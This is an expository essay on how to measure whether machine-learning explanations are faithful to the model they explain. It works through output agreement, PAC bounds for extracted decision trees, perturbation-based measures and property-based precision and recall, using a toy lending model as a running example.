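# Measuring Explanation Fidelity: Output Agreement, Shared Properties and Probabilistic Guarantees

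## Models, explanations and what faithfulness asks

An explanation of a machine-learning model is faithful if it accurately reflects the model, and its fidelity is any numerical measure of how accurately it does so. The model is a function M that a training algorithm has fitted to data. It takes an input such as a loan application and returns an output such as "approve". An explanation E is any simpler account of M for people who use the model, check it or are affected by its decisions.

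Some models, such as a short list of if-then rules, need no separate explanation because anyone can read them. Others need one, according to Rudin (2018) in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, because the function is too complicated for any human to follow or because it is proprietary. COMPAS, a proprietary commercial tool that the US justice system uses in parole and bail decisions, takes more than 130 factors. The law has also started to create demand for explanations, and Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains a right to one. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) observe in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that, however lawyers settle the wording, a developer must base the explanation on the decision function and the case at hand rather than simply invent it.

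For high-stakes decisions, Rudin would rather avoid the problem by using models simple enough to read. She reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. But Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that "inherently interpretable" is itself a claim that needs checking for faithfulness. Their example is attention, a mechanism in language models that weights the words of the input. Many researchers treated the weights as a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on that interpretation.

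### Four forms of explanation

A surrogate is a second, simpler model that imitates the outputs of M. In the 1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* described Trepan, an algorithm that grows a small decision tree from a neural network. Trepan generates inputs, runs the network on them and fits the tree to the results. Ordinary tree-growing runs short of examples deep in the tree, but Trepan can always generate more. A surrogate may also imitate M only near one input. LIME, described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), makes altered copies of an input, records M's output for each, and fits a linear model that gives the most weight to the copies closest to the original.

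The weights of that linear model also serve as an attribution, a score for each input feature that is meant to measure its influence on one output. Two other common attribution methods are SHAP, which uses the Shapley value from game theory, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradient of M along a line from a baseline input to the actual one. In both, the scores sum to the difference between M's output on the actual input and its output at the baseline (or its average output, if the baseline is a distribution). Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) note in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that a list of scores cannot be run on a new input to produce an output. The usual workaround is to keep the high-scoring features, reset the rest to baseline values and run M on the result.

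An explainer can also name the features that suffice for a prediction without scoring them, as in "income is high and debt is low, so approve". The strictest version is the abductive explanation, which *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) defines as a minimal set of feature values such that every input sharing those values gets the same prediction. If any one value is removed, the guarantee fails. Looser versions require only that the prediction stay the same with high probability.

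Text is the form that most people would recognise as an explanation, and the hardest to connect to the model's computation. One way to produce it is to train a separate generator on human-written explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg remark that such a generator learns to produce convincing explanations, with no guarantee that they are faithful. Language models that write out their own reasoning have a related weakness. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), ordinary training does not favour stated reasoning that reflects the computation over reasoning that does not.

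### Faithfulness, plausibility and accuracy

Jacovi and Goldberg call an interpretation plausible if it convinces humans, and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's true reasoning process. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) fully separates the two by defining plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is, regardless of whether it is faithful or the model is correct. The persuasiveness of an explanation, its faithfulness and the correctness of the model are therefore three separate properties.

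Jacovi and Goldberg invented a case in which explanations are useful but completely unfaithful. A system highlights parts of a text to explain each output. It highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights, catch more errors and do better at their task, although the highlights are by design unrelated to how the model reached its output.

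An explanation can also look wrong and still be faithful to the model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME traced one of its predictions to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". These words have nothing to do with religion, but "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation looked wrong because the model was relying on an accident of the data. A reader who sees only an odd explanation cannot tell whether the model or the explanation method is at fault. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about heat-maps of images.

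An explanation's accuracy can be lower or higher than its fidelity. On a heart-disease data set, Craven and Shavlik's tree agreed with its network on 94.1% of test cases but gave the correct diagnosis in only 81.8%. On a data set of DNA promoters, the tree was correct on 87.6% of cases and agreed with the network on 85.7%. The two measures still constrain each other. The promoter network was wrong on 9.4% of cases and the tree departed from it on 14.3%, so the tree had to be right on at least 76.3%. An explanation with high fidelity to an accurate model is therefore accurate too, while one with high fidelity to a bad model reproduces its mistakes, which is what someone investigating that model needs.

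Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore does not measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could judge faithfulness would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also rule out scoring against human-written reference answers, because a model's wrong predictions need explaining as much as its right ones. That leaves testing the explanation against the model's behaviour, with a test it could fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites a well-known example by Adebayo and colleagues: if a method returns the same explanation after the model's weights are randomised, it was not explaining the model.

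There is less agreement on how much faithfulness is enough. Rudin argues that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, since a perfect one would equal the model and could replace it. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, its reader can't be sure whether a given case is among the 10% it gets wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg also think that strict faithfulness is out of reach, but they conclude that researchers should measure degrees of faithfulness for each task or region of inputs. Both arguments treat an explanation as a stand-in for the whole model, but an explanation can cover just part of it. The statement "Every applicant with high income and low debt gets a loan" leaves most of a lender's model undescribed and may still be exactly true. Considering statements about the model one at a time helps to distinguish incomplete explanations from false ones.

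### Properties

A property is a statement that is true or false of a model. The simplest kind concerns a single output, such as "the model approves this applicant". A property of a neighbourhood describes how the model behaves near one input, such as "a slightly higher credit score would lower this applicant's predicted risk of default". Rejected applicants tend to want this kind of information. A property of the whole function, such as "the output never depends on gender", covers every possible input, so a single counterexample, however rare, makes it false.

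A property of a population also depends on who the inputs are. "The model approves men and women at the same rate" can be true of a lender's customers in one city and false in the next, even if the model stays the same. Equal approval rates are easy to confuse with a model that never depends on gender. Rudin notes that most models of reoffending use age and criminal history but not race explicitly, though both features correlate with race in the data. Such a model can flag one group more often without using race. Rudin imagines a surrogate that uses this correlation to explain a prediction with "because they are black". The surrogate could match the model's outputs closely and still be wrong about what the model uses.

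All of these treat M as a function from inputs to outputs. Properties of internal parts depend on more than that function. Two networks can give the same output on every input, yet switching off a particular unit may change the output of only one of them. Internal properties are also harder to check. An analyst may be able to read a concept off a unit that plays no causal role in the output, so the test has to be an intervention, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* warns that the intervention can itself be invalid.

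### Reading rules

Checking a decision tree against a property is straightforward because the tree is itself a function. An attribution is a list of numbers, so a score such as "Gender: 0.02" is neither true nor false of a lender's model until someone specifies what the number means. A reading rule is a convention that specifies what the numbers mean, such as "a zero score means the feature has no influence".

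In practice, readers tend to supply the rule themselves. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *ExSum*, describe the result as an informal understanding that people derive from a handful of explanations. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, quote a published study of eligibility criteria for clinical trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival. They prove that this inference fails in general for SHAP, Integrated Gradients and any other method that satisfies the same two basic axioms. A positive score also does not imply that raising the feature raises the output. These inferences fail partly because the scores depend on how the model behaves at the baseline, which may be far from the input being explained.

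A rule is still needed because no setting is neutral. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces the differences between methods to choices that users seldom see, such as what it means for a feature to be "absent". For a Shapley value, the analyst can replace the absent feature with values drawn at random, or with values that typically accompany the features still present. The two replacements give the same scores only when the features are independent.

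For generated text, even what to explain is a choice. Language models produce text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and each new token becomes input for the next. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, applied Integrated Gradients to a model answering 120 factual questions. When all the preceding text could receive a score, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the total and the question received 25%. These scores are a reasonable measure of what helped predict the next token. Someone who wants to know which part of the question led to the answer needs a different scoring rule, and would be wrong to conclude from these scores that the question hardly mattered.

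### A lender with eight kinds of applicant

A toy lending model, small enough to check by hand, uses three yes/no features of each application: high income (I), low debt (D) and membership of a certain group (G). The model approves when I and (D or G) hold. A proposed surrogate approves when I and D hold.

| I | D | G | Model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | reject | reject |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | reject | reject |
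| 0 | 1 | 0 | reject | reject |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | reject | reject |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | reject | reject |
| **1** | **0** | **1** | **approve** | **reject** |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | approve | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | approve | approve |

The applicant in the last row has all three features. The approval has two correct abductive explanations, "high income and low debt" and "high income and group membership". A text explanation would probably give the first, which sounds better.

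To compute an attribution, we count approval as 1 and rejection as 0, and treat the eight rows as equally likely. The expected output is 3/8 before any of the applicant's features are known, and it changes as the features are revealed one at a time. A feature's Shapley value is the average change from revealing it, over all six possible orders. The values are 11/24 for income and 1/12 each for debt and group, which add up to the 5/8 difference between the starting expectation and the actual output. All three scores are right if a positive score means "the feature matters for some applicant", but the scores for debt and group are wrong if it means "changing this feature alone would change this decision", because the applicant would still be approved if only one of those two changed.

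The choice of rule also determines how much a reader learns. Günther and colleagues count an explanation as non-trivial only if it rules out some function that the prediction alone left open. There are 256 ways to assign approve or reject to the eight rows, and 128 of them approve this applicant. Suppose a method gave group a score of zero. If that means "group never matters", 8 of the 128 functions remain possible. If it means "group makes no difference for this applicant", 64 do.

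The surrogate disagrees with the model in one row, the applicant with high income and high debt who belongs to the group. If all eight rows are equally likely, the surrogate and the model agree on 7 of 8 cases, or 87.5%. If 40% of the lender's actual applicants fall in that row, they agree on 60% of applicants, and if none do, they agree on all of them. Group membership decides the outcome in that row, so an auditor looking for discrimination would care about it however few applicants it contained. Whether the surrogate is a good explanation depends on what it should agree with the model about and how that agreement is weighted, which the 87.5% figure leaves open.

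## Fidelity as agreement on outputs

The 87.5% in the lending example is a measurement of output agreement, the oldest number for fidelity and still the easiest to defend. For a classifier, it is the probability that the explanation and the model give the same output on an input x drawn from a stated distribution D:

output agreement = P(E(x) = M(x))

To estimate agreement, an analyst draws inputs from D, runs both the model and the explanation on them, and counts the matches. Nobody has to label the inputs, because the right answer is whatever the model returns. The model can be of any kind, since the analyst only needs to query it. If agreement is 95%, someone who uses the explanation to predict the model's next output will be right 95 times in 100, as long as the inputs keep coming from D.

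A high score also limits how much the surrogate's overall rates can differ from the model's. If a surrogate and a lender's model disagree on at most 5% of applicants, their approval rates and error rates each differ by at most five percentage points. An auditor can therefore use the surrogate to estimate either rate to within five points. This margin holds only for all applicants together, and the surrogate and the model could still disagree on every applicant in a small group.

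A surrogate can also score high without explaining anything if the model usually gives the same output. If a lender rejects 95% of applicants, the surrogate "reject everyone" has 95% agreement. In the toy example, where the model rejects five of the eight kinds of applicant, that surrogate has 62.5% agreement. The rule "high income and low debt" scores 25 points higher, and only that gain should count in its favor.

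Numerical outputs, such as a predicted risk of default, rarely match exactly, so the usual measure is the mean of (M(x) − E(x))² over D. This mean depends on the units, so analysts often divide it by the variance of the model's outputs and subtract the result from 1. A surrogate that always returns the model's average output then scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

LIME chooses its linear model E by a weighted version of this squared difference, and looks for the smallest value of

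sum over altered copies z of w(z) · (M(z) − E(z))²

plus a penalty for using many features. The user sets how fast the weight w(z) shrinks with distance from the original input. The choice of region matters even in the toy example. Suppose we count only an applicant and the three others who differ from that applicant in one feature. Around the applicant with all three features, the surrogate agrees with the model in three cases out of four. Around the applicant with none of them, it agrees in all four.

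### A guarantee for extracted trees

Agreement on a test sample only estimates agreement under D. Craven and Shavlik reported sample agreement for the trees that Trepan grew. Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, wanted a guarantee. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a framework from the 1980s for working out how much data a learner needs. They define the probabilistic fidelity of a tree as one minus the probability, under D, that the tree and the model classify an input differently. For yes/no outputs, this is the same as output agreement. Their new result is a bound on how many queries m are enough to ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, a fidelity of at least 1 − ε.

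The proof starts from a bad tree, meaning one that disagrees with the model on more than a share ε of inputs. The chance that it matches the model on all m random inputs is below (1 − ε)^m, which shrinks quickly as m grows. But the algorithm picks its tree after seeing the sample, and one of the many candidates might match by luck. Multiplying by the number of candidates N covers all of them at once, and m has to be large enough to bring the product down to δ. Since extracted trees seldom match the sample perfectly, Ozaki and colleagues extend the argument to trees that make up to k mistakes on it. Their condition is m ≥ k/ε together with

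m ≥ (1/ε) · (ln(N · (k + 1) · ε^(1−k) / δ) + k) + k

As printed, the formula can give too few queries. With two candidate trees, k = 0, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, it gives zero. One step of the proof multiplies the chance of making no mistakes by an unjustified extra factor of ε. The error does not matter at the settings used in the experiments. For the smallest sample, a direct calculation puts the chance of ending up with a bad tree at no more than about 3%, below the allowed 10%.

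The theorem also assumes that some candidate tree reproduces the model exactly, which seems unlikely for a language model. The guarantee doesn't depend on this assumption, because it covers any candidate tree that makes at most k mistakes on the sample. The assumption only ensures that such a tree exists.

Ozaki and colleagues tried the method on gender bias in four language models that can fill in a missing word, two versions of BERT and two of the related model RoBERTa. Each test sentence had the form "… was born after 1970 in Africa and is a singer", and the model chose "she" or "he" for the gap. Five birth periods, nine locations and eight occupations make 360 sentences. The team set ε to 0.2 and δ to 0.1, to guarantee at least 80% agreement with 90% confidence. They varied the trees from 3 to 18 internal nodes and k from 0 to 15, and the formula required between 124 and 546 queries.

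With only 360 sentences in existence, they could also check the promise against the truth. These are averages over ten runs with ten-node trees, k = 10 and 409 queries:

| Model | Mistakes on the 409 sampled sentences | Mistakes on all 360 sentences | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 9.1 | 14.5 | 96.0% |
| BERT-large | 1.0 | 3.2 | 99.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 8.2 | 20.2 | 94.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | 5.2 | 9.8 | 97.3% |

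The trees did much better than the guaranteed 80%. They also made it easy to see that the choice of pronoun depended mostly on the occupation. "Nurse → female" made up half of the common rules the team extracted, followed by "industrialist → male" with 18% and "footballer → male" with 16%. These results agree with an earlier study that used a different method on the same models.

The experiment shows that the procedure is feasible, but it gives less evidence that the bound is useful. Six of the sixteen sample sizes exceed 360, the total number of sentences, so in those cases querying every sentence once would have taken fewer queries and given the exact answer. The bound also requires many samples because it has to cover every tree the algorithm might have chosen. For a tree that is already fixed, eleven fresh inputs without a disagreement would support the same 80% claim. The figures also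 describe only 360 equally likely sentences from one template, which are very different from the text that people give these models.

Because the extra inputs that Trepan generates deep in a tree no longer come from D, the guarantee does not cover them. Ozaki and colleagues leave extending their theorem to such inputs for future work.

### Measures that alter the input

An attribution has no outputs of its own to compare with the model's. It can still be tested through its predictions about change. If a feature has a high score, altering that feature should move the output a lot. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, turned this idea into a measure called infidelity. Let φ be the list of scores and u a random change, which the analyst subtracts from the input. Then

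infidelity = mean over u of (u · φ − (M(x) − M(x − u)))²

The product u · φ multiplies each feature's change by its score and adds up the results, which gives the drop in output that the attribution predicts. The actual drop is M(x) − M(x − u). Lower infidelity is better.

The toy applicant has all three features and needs income and one of the other two for approval. We can compare two attributions for this applicant. The first gives income a score of 1 and the others 0. The second uses Shapley values, which are 2/3 for income and 1/6 each for debt and group if an absent feature counts as 0. We calculated the earlier Shapley values by averaging over all applicants instead.

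| Features set to 0 | Actual drop | Drop predicted by "income only" | Drop predicted by Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| income | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| debt | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| group | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| debt, group | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| income, debt | 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| income, group | 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| all three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Which attribution has the lower infidelity depends on which changes the analyst tries. If u changes only one feature at a time, "income only" has an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley values have 1/18, or about 0.06. If all seven changes are equally likely, "income only" has 1/7, or about 0.14, and the Shapley values have 2/21, or about 0.10.

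In general, the distribution of the input changes u determines which attribution has the lowest infidelity, because finding that attribution is a least-squares problem of fitting the changes in output to the changes in input. Yeh and colleagues prove that several well-known methods are each optimal for some distribution. Occlusion, which scores a feature by the drop in output when it is removed, is optimal when features are set to zero one at a time. The gradient is optimal for tiny changes to single features, and Shapley values are optimal for a certain weighting of feature subsets. Infidelity therefore can't show which of these methods is better until someone has justified a choice of changes on other grounds.

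Yeh and colleagues see this flexibility as a strength because analysts can tailor the changes to the data. For images, they propose blanking out whole squares, because when only a few scattered pixels are missing, the surrounding pixels still contain most of the information.

Other explanations name a set of features R without scoring them. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare infidelity with two measures for this form that DeYoung and colleagues introduced for text. Write s for the probability that the model assigns to the class it originally predicted. Then

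sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

A good explanation has low sufficiency, despite the name, because the named features alone should preserve the prediction. It has high comprehensiveness, because removing them should destroy it. These are the results for the same applicant, again with 0 for anything removed:

| Named reasons | Sufficiency (0 is best) | Comprehensiveness (1 is best) |
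|---|---|---|
| income, debt | 0 | 1 |
| income | 1 | 1 |
| debt, group | 1 | 1 |
| debt | 1 | 0 |
| income, debt, group | 0 | 1 |

The explanation "debt and group" has the maximum comprehensiveness score although it omits income, without which nobody gets a loan. Sufficiency detects this omission. Neither measure penalizes the explanation in the last row for listing everything, so comparisons are only fair between explanations of similar length.

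Shanklin and colleagues argue that the two measures test different claims. A reader may take "because of income" to mean that the approval depended on income, which is true here, or that income was enough for approval, which is false. They also prove that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree about which of two explanations is more faithful. In their view, no measure is correct in general, and an analyst first has to decide what the explanation claims.

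### Inputs unlike the training data

In the toy example, setting a feature to 0 produces another possible applicant. But setting pixels to black produces a photograph with black patches, and deleting words produces a sentence that nobody would write. The model's training data contained few or no such inputs, so its output on them may be erratic. If the score for "heron" drops sharply when an analyst blacks out the beak, the model may have relied on the beak, or it may respond badly to black patches.

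The problem can reverse the verdict of a test. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2025), in *F-Fidelity*, studied a common pair of measures that resemble comprehensiveness and sufficiency but use the model's accuracy over a whole data set:

Fid+ = accuracy on the original inputs − accuracy with R removed

Fid− = accuracy on the original inputs − accuracy with only R kept

They found that these measures sometimes rated completely random explanations above explanations that matched the known relevant features. Both measures have another limitation as tests of faithfulness, because accuracy compares the model's predictions with the true labels. If the model misclassifies an image before the removal and gives it a different wrong label afterward, the change doesn't affect accuracy.

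ROAR ("remove and retrain"), an early fix from 2019, removes from the training images the features that an explanation method ranks highest, trains a new model on the altered images and measures how far accuracy falls. Because the new model has been trained on images with holes, the holes no longer disrupt its predictions. But Zheng and colleagues point to later work which found that the pattern of holes can itself reveal the class. For example, removing exactly the pixels of a bird leaves a bird-shaped hole. ROAR also requires a separate round of training for every explanation method compared.

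A more basic difficulty is that the retrained model isn't the one that needed explaining. Suppose two features always carry the same information and the original model uses only the first. An explanation that names the first is faithful. But when that feature is removed, the retrained model can learn to use the second, so accuracy stays the same and ROAR counts the explanation as a failure. The test comes closer to measuring how much information about the label the remaining features contain.

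For graph networks, which process data such as molecules as nodes and connections, a 2024 measure called Robust Fidelity leaves the model alone and removes less. Instead of deleting the whole explanation, it deletes a random share α of it, and averages over many such deletions:

RFid+ = accuracy on the original inputs − accuracy with a random share α of R removed

RFid− does the same to the features outside R. With α = 1, the measures equal Fid+ and Fid−. Smaller values of α keep the altered graph closer to the original but weaken the signal. Zheng and colleagues object that some models behave unreliably even after small deletions, and that removing a fixed share of a large explanation is still a large deletion.

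F-Fidelity combines the two approaches. Zheng and colleagues first fine-tune a copy of the model on inputs with randomly chosen parts missing, up to a share β of the whole input. Because the parts are chosen at random, they carry no information about the explanation, and one copy works for every explanation method. They then run the robust measures on this copy, never removing more than β of the input. For example, suppose an input has 1,000 elements, β is 10%, and the explanation names 200 elements. Deleting 80% of those 200 would remove 160, which exceeds the limit of 100, so the procedure lowers the deletion rate to 50%.

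The F-Fidelity paper tests its measure on explanations whose correct ranking is already known. It takes a good explanation method and adds increasing amounts of random noise to its scores, so that each version should be worse than the one before. On images, time series and text, F-Fidelity recovered the correct order more reliably than the earlier measures. The paper also shows that, for a faithful method, the measure stays flat and then changes level as the number of removed features varies, which reveals how many features matter.

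This is good evidence that F-Fidelity detects noise, but weaker evidence that it would detect a neat, plausible explanation that is wrong, which is more worrying. The fine-tuned copy also differs from the original model, though presumably less than a retrained one does. The cap limits how much of the input is removed, but not which parts. Fine-tuning can remove any part of the input, while the test for important features removes only parts of the explanation, so the altered inputs may still differ somewhat from those used in fine-tuning.

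*The Directed Prediction Change* (Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different weakness. Infidelity is an average over random changes, so estimating it takes many queries and gives a slightly different result each time. The paper modifies an older measure, Prediction Change, to account for the direction of each change and the sign of each score. In tests on skin-lesion images and financial records, with two models, seven explanation methods and 4,744 explanations, the new measure ran almost ten times faster than infidelity and gave the same result on every run. Iselborn and colleagues say it captures the same property as infidelity for small, local changes. However, it still works by altering inputs, so its results can be misleading, even though they are reproducible, if the model has never seen anything like the altered inputs.

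Plain output agreement avoids these problems as long as D consists of realistic inputs. LIME also measures agreement, but it doesn't avoid them because its altered copies can be as unrealistic as an image with holes.

### Simpler explanations and where they fail

Even with realistic inputs and unlimited queries, a simple explanation may never reach 100% agreement with the model. *The Explainability Trilemma*, a 2026 post in the newsletter *Burden of Proof*, tells regulators that they can have any two of powerful models, simple explanations and low explanation error, but not all three. The trilemma comes from *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025), which presents it as a theorem.

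Rao measures a function's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that computes it. His central theorem is that an explanation that is less complex than the model by more than a fixed constant must differ from the model on at least one input. The proof is short. If the two agreed on every input, they would be the same function, so the explanation's short program would also compute the model. The model would then be no more complex than the explanation, which contradicts the assumption.

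The theorem is correct, but it guarantees only that there is at least one disagreement, not how many there are or where they lie. Rao's proof of the trilemma needs more than this. It uses the smallest gap between two different outputs as a lower limit on the worst error of any simpler explanation, and Rao asserts that this limit is too large to neglect for sufficiently complex models. But the limit doesn't grow with complexity. For a model that answers yes or no, it means only that there is a disagreement somewhere. For a model whose output can be any real number, the limit is zero, because two different outputs can be arbitrarily close.

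Rao also claims that a simpler explanation must have some error on average. This is false when D leaves out the inputs on which the two functions differ, as in the lending example if no applicant falls in the disputed row.

Rao's strongest result about averages concerns random functions, where a coin toss decides whether the model answers "yes" or "no" to each of the 2^n strings of n bits. Rao states that, almost certainly, any explanation even slightly shorter than a full table of the answers is wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. This can't be right as stated, because an explanation could list three quarters of the answers and give "no" for the rest, and it would be wrong on only about an eighth of inputs. His proof does work for explanations up to about 18% of the length of the table. With 20-bit inputs that is roughly 24 kilobytes, far more than anyone would accept as a simple explanation,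 so the correction hardly matters for human readers. A more important limitation is that trained models aren't random functions. They work on new data because they have picked up regularities, and an explanation can use the same regularities.

Kolmogorov complexity is also a poor guide to which models are hard to explain. A network with a million weights may compute only "high income and low debt". Its shortest program is then short, and a one-line rule can explain it perfectly without violating the theorem. Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, and a model's size doesn't show whether the theorem rules out a given explanation.

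Rao's paper also has more encouraging results. If the model's output changes smoothly, a small enough neighbourhood of any input has a very simple accurate explanation, since the output there is nearly constant. The explanation "nearby applicants get about the same score" is accurate but not very informative, which is a problem for any measure based on agreement alone. Explanations can also be shorter when real data occupy only a small part of the possible inputs. For smooth models, if records with 1,000 features actually vary in only about ten independent ways, the length sufficient for an accurate explanation grows with an exponent of ten instead of 1,000.

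*The Explainability Trilemma* accepts that the unavoidable disagreement may be harmless. For example, a simple explanation of a model that reads retinal scans might fail only for combinations of measurements that can't occur in an eye. The post adds that this holds only while the model receives the same kinds of input. A new patient population, a new type of scanner or an adversary could produce inputs for which the explanation fails.

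Whether the disagreements are harmless depends on where they occur, which an average over D doesn't show. The tree for RoBERTa-base was wrong on about 20 of 360 sentences, which cover eight occupations with 45 sentences each. Agreement would be 94.4% whether those errors were spread across all eight occupations or all fell on sentences about violinists, making the tree wrong on nearly half of them. Using the worst-case error instead doesn't help with yes/no outputs, because it is 1 for every explanation that is wrong anywhere.

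Rao suggests that regulators should specify, for each purpose, which part of the input space matters, how much error they will tolerate there and what kind of explanation they will accept. An auditor could then demand 99% agreement among applicants with high income and high debt, however few they are. Under Rao's definition, an explanation must still be a function that returns an output for every input in the region. A partial statement such as "every applicant with high income and low debt gets a loan" gives no output for other applicants, so neither his theorem nor output agreement applies to it.

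## Fidelity as the probability of sharing the model's properties

To score partial statements as well as surrogates, we can check an explanation property by property. We choose a set of properties, give each a weight so that the weights add up to 1, and draw a property p at random according to those weights. Three probabilities then describe how well an explanation E matches the model M:

property recall = P(p holds in E, given that p holds in M)

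property precision = P(p holds in M, given that p holds in E)

property agreement = P(p is true of both or false of both)

An explanation loses recall when it misses something true of the model and precision when it implies something false. Which error is worse depends on the use. Subhash and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant who receives a list of changes to make. Precision matters most there, because a false entry wastes the applicant's effort. A scientist who studies a model of protein interactions to make discoveries can discard false leads and would rather have a few of them than overlook a real one.

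This general form is a reconstruction from narrower measures, since no paper appears to define fidelity in quite this way. The idea behind it is much older than explainable AI. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, treated objects as collections of features and proposed that similarity rises with the features two objects share and falls with those that only one of them has:

similarity = θ · (shared) − α · (only in the first) − β · (only in the second)

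Recall and precision use the same three quantities but divide instead of subtracting. Recall is the shared weight divided by the total weight of the model's properties, and precision is the shared weight divided by the total weight of the explanation's properties. The philosopher of science Weisberg also drew on Tversky's idea in *Getting Serious about Similarity* to describe how a scientific model resembles the part of the world it represents.

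Within machine learning, Shanklin and colleagues come close to this definition with their faithfulness functional. It consists of a distribution over comparisons between the explained input and other inputs, a rule that scores the model's response to each comparison, and a rule that combines the scores. Infidelity fits this pattern because it is computed by making random changes to the input, scoring each one by squared error and averaging the scores. But the functional covers only explanations of a single output, so it can't be applied to a statement about a whole population, such as "approval rates are equal across groups".

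Output agreement is a special case of the property-based form. Let every property be a statement of the form "the output at x is y", with x drawn from the distribution D and y drawn at random from the possible outputs. For each x, exactly one of these statements is true of the model and exactly one is true of the surrogate, so recall and precision both equal P(E(x) = M(x)). Property agreement also equals this probability when there are two possible outputs, but not when there are more. Suppose a model classifies images of the ten digits and a surrogate gets every one of its outputs wrong. If the model classifies an image as a 3 and the surrogate classifies it as an 8, the statements about the other eight digits are false of both. Property agreement is therefore 80%, although output agreement is zero.

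At the other extreme, the set may contain a single property. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) uses the term "fairness preservation" when the model and the explanation have identical fairness properties, even if they differ in other ways.

### Explanations that are not functions

To decide whether a property "holds in" an explanation other than a surrogate, we can use Günther and colleagues' idea that an informative explanation rules out some functions. A reading rule first turns the explanation into definite claims, which narrow down the possible functions. A property holds in the explanation if it is true of every function that remains. If it is true of some and false of others, the explanation doesn't determine whether the property holds.

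For instance, the rule "every applicant with high income and low debt gets a loan" fixes the output for two of the eight kinds of applicant, so 64 of the 256 possible functions remain. We can compare this rule with the surrogate "approve when income is high and debt is low" on the 16 statements of the form "the output for this kind of applicant is approve" or "is reject". Eight of these statements are true of the model.

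| Explanation | Statements that hold in it | How many are true of the model | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | 8 | 7 | 7/8 | 7/8 |
| Rule | 2 | 2 | 2/8 | 2/2 |

The rule is never wrong but doesn't cover every case, while the surrogate covers every case and makes one mistake. Property agreement has no obvious value for the rule, because it depends on how we count the cases where the rule makes no prediction.

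Some researchers insist on perfect precision. *Why Not?* (2026) concerns software that plans missions by solving an optimization problem, and it requires every claim in an explanation to be checkable against that problem. When a user asks why the plan leaves out a certain item, the explanation must cite constraints that are in the problem and that together make it impossible to include the item. Dropping any one of them must make inclusion possible again. The paper also requires completeness, but only in the sense that the cited constraints must be enough to answer the user's question, so an explanation can omit nearly everything else about the planner.

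### Six properties of the lender

Six broader properties are closer to what an auditor might want to know than the 16 statements about single outputs are. As before, all eight kinds of applicant are equally likely.

| Property | Model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Approval never falls when income rises | true | true |
| Approval never falls when debt becomes low | true | true |
| High income is necessary for approval | true | true |
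| Low debt is necessary for approval | false | true |
| Group has no effect | false | true |
| Approval rates are equal across groups | false | true |

The model lacks the last property because it approves 50% of group members and 25% of everyone else. The surrogate approves 25% of each.

With equal weights, recall is 3/3, precision is 3/6 and agreement is 3/6. If fidelity means the probability that a property of the model also holds in the explanation, which is recall, the surrogate has a perfect score. Yet an auditor relying on it would believe that group membership plays no role. Even "reject everyone" gets the same three scores. It treats both groups alike, and since it approves nobody, it's trivially true that nobody gets a loan without high income. Very simple functions tend to have many regularities of this kind, so a list of them favors such functions.

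*Fairwashing* (2019) warns that a surrogate can have high output agreement with a model but look much fairer. The surrogate here also fits this pattern. Its output agreement is 87.5%, but its gap in approval rates is zero, compared with 25 percentage points for the model.

All three of the surrogate's false properties come from the one row where it disagrees with the model. Output agreement counts that row as one case in eight, but the six-property score counts it three times because three of the chosen properties depend on it.

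### Negations and paraphrases

Recall is no longer perfect if the set also contains the negation of each property, such as "low debt is not necessary for approval". Exactly one statement in each pair is true of the model, so the model has six of the twelve properties. The surrogate has three of those six, so recall falls to 50%. Precision and agreement are also 50%.

The three measures are equal for a surrogate when each property has the same weight as its negation. The model and the surrogate then each have properties with half the total weight. If they agree on a share a of the property–negation pairs, the properties they share have weight a/2, and dividing by one half gives a. A surrogate that lacks one of the model's properties has the negation instead, so omissions and errors are the same. They remain different for explanations that can assert neither a property nor its negation. For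 example, the 16 statements about single outputs include their negations, but the rule still had much higher precision than recall on them.

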